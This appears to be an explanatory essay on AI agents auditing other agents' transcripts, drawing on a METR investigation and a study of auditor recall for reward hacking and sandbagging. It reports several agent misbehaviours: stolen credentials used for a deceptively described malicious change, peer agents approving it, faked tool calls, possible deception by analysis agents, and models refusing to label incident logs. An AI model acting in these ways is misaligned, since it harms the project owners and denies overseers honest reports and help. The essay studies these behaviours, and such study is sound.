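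METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read these records and picked out passages for people to check. This cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the three investigators could check only part of it.

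METR calls its own analysis agents "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data when making a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expects that other errors remain, and believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which was a less obvious problem. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. This is a mistake about stated intent, because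 other agents' approval cannot extend what the original task allowed.

METR also could not rule out that the analysis agents were deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that METR used to investigate them. METR saw no specific case of lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Around 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked, though all the fakes METR found were small and easy to spot.

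METR still says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, which seems right given the amount of text. An unreliable judge is better suited to investigating than to acting as a gate, because people can correct a wrong finding before anyone acts on it. Some findings are also easy to check without trusting an agent's interpretation. For example, METR tested its method for reconstructing when actions happened against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

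Safeguards can hinder investigators as well as gates. METR had trouble with the filters that restrict cybersecurity work until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the logs. An organization that plans to use a model after an incident should check in advance whether the model will read incident records.

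Hall and Thompson tested other models on agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labeled by hand. The models looked for specific kinds of misbehavior rather than any mismatch with a stated intent. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best one caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not for catching nearly every case.

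The arithmetic supports them, within limits. If q is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, then

true share = (q − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 1,250 of 10,000 transcripts, or 12.5%. The formula gives a true share of 10%, or 1,000 transcripts. The auditor misses 200 of these, and 450 of its 1,250 flags are wrong, but the estimate of the total is still correct.

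When misbehavior is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make the estimate far too high or too low. If the true share were 0.1% and the false-positive rate were 5.5% instead of the assumed 5%, the formula would give 0.77%, almost eight times too high. For rare misbehavior, people would have to read a sample of the flagged transcripts and count how many actually show it.
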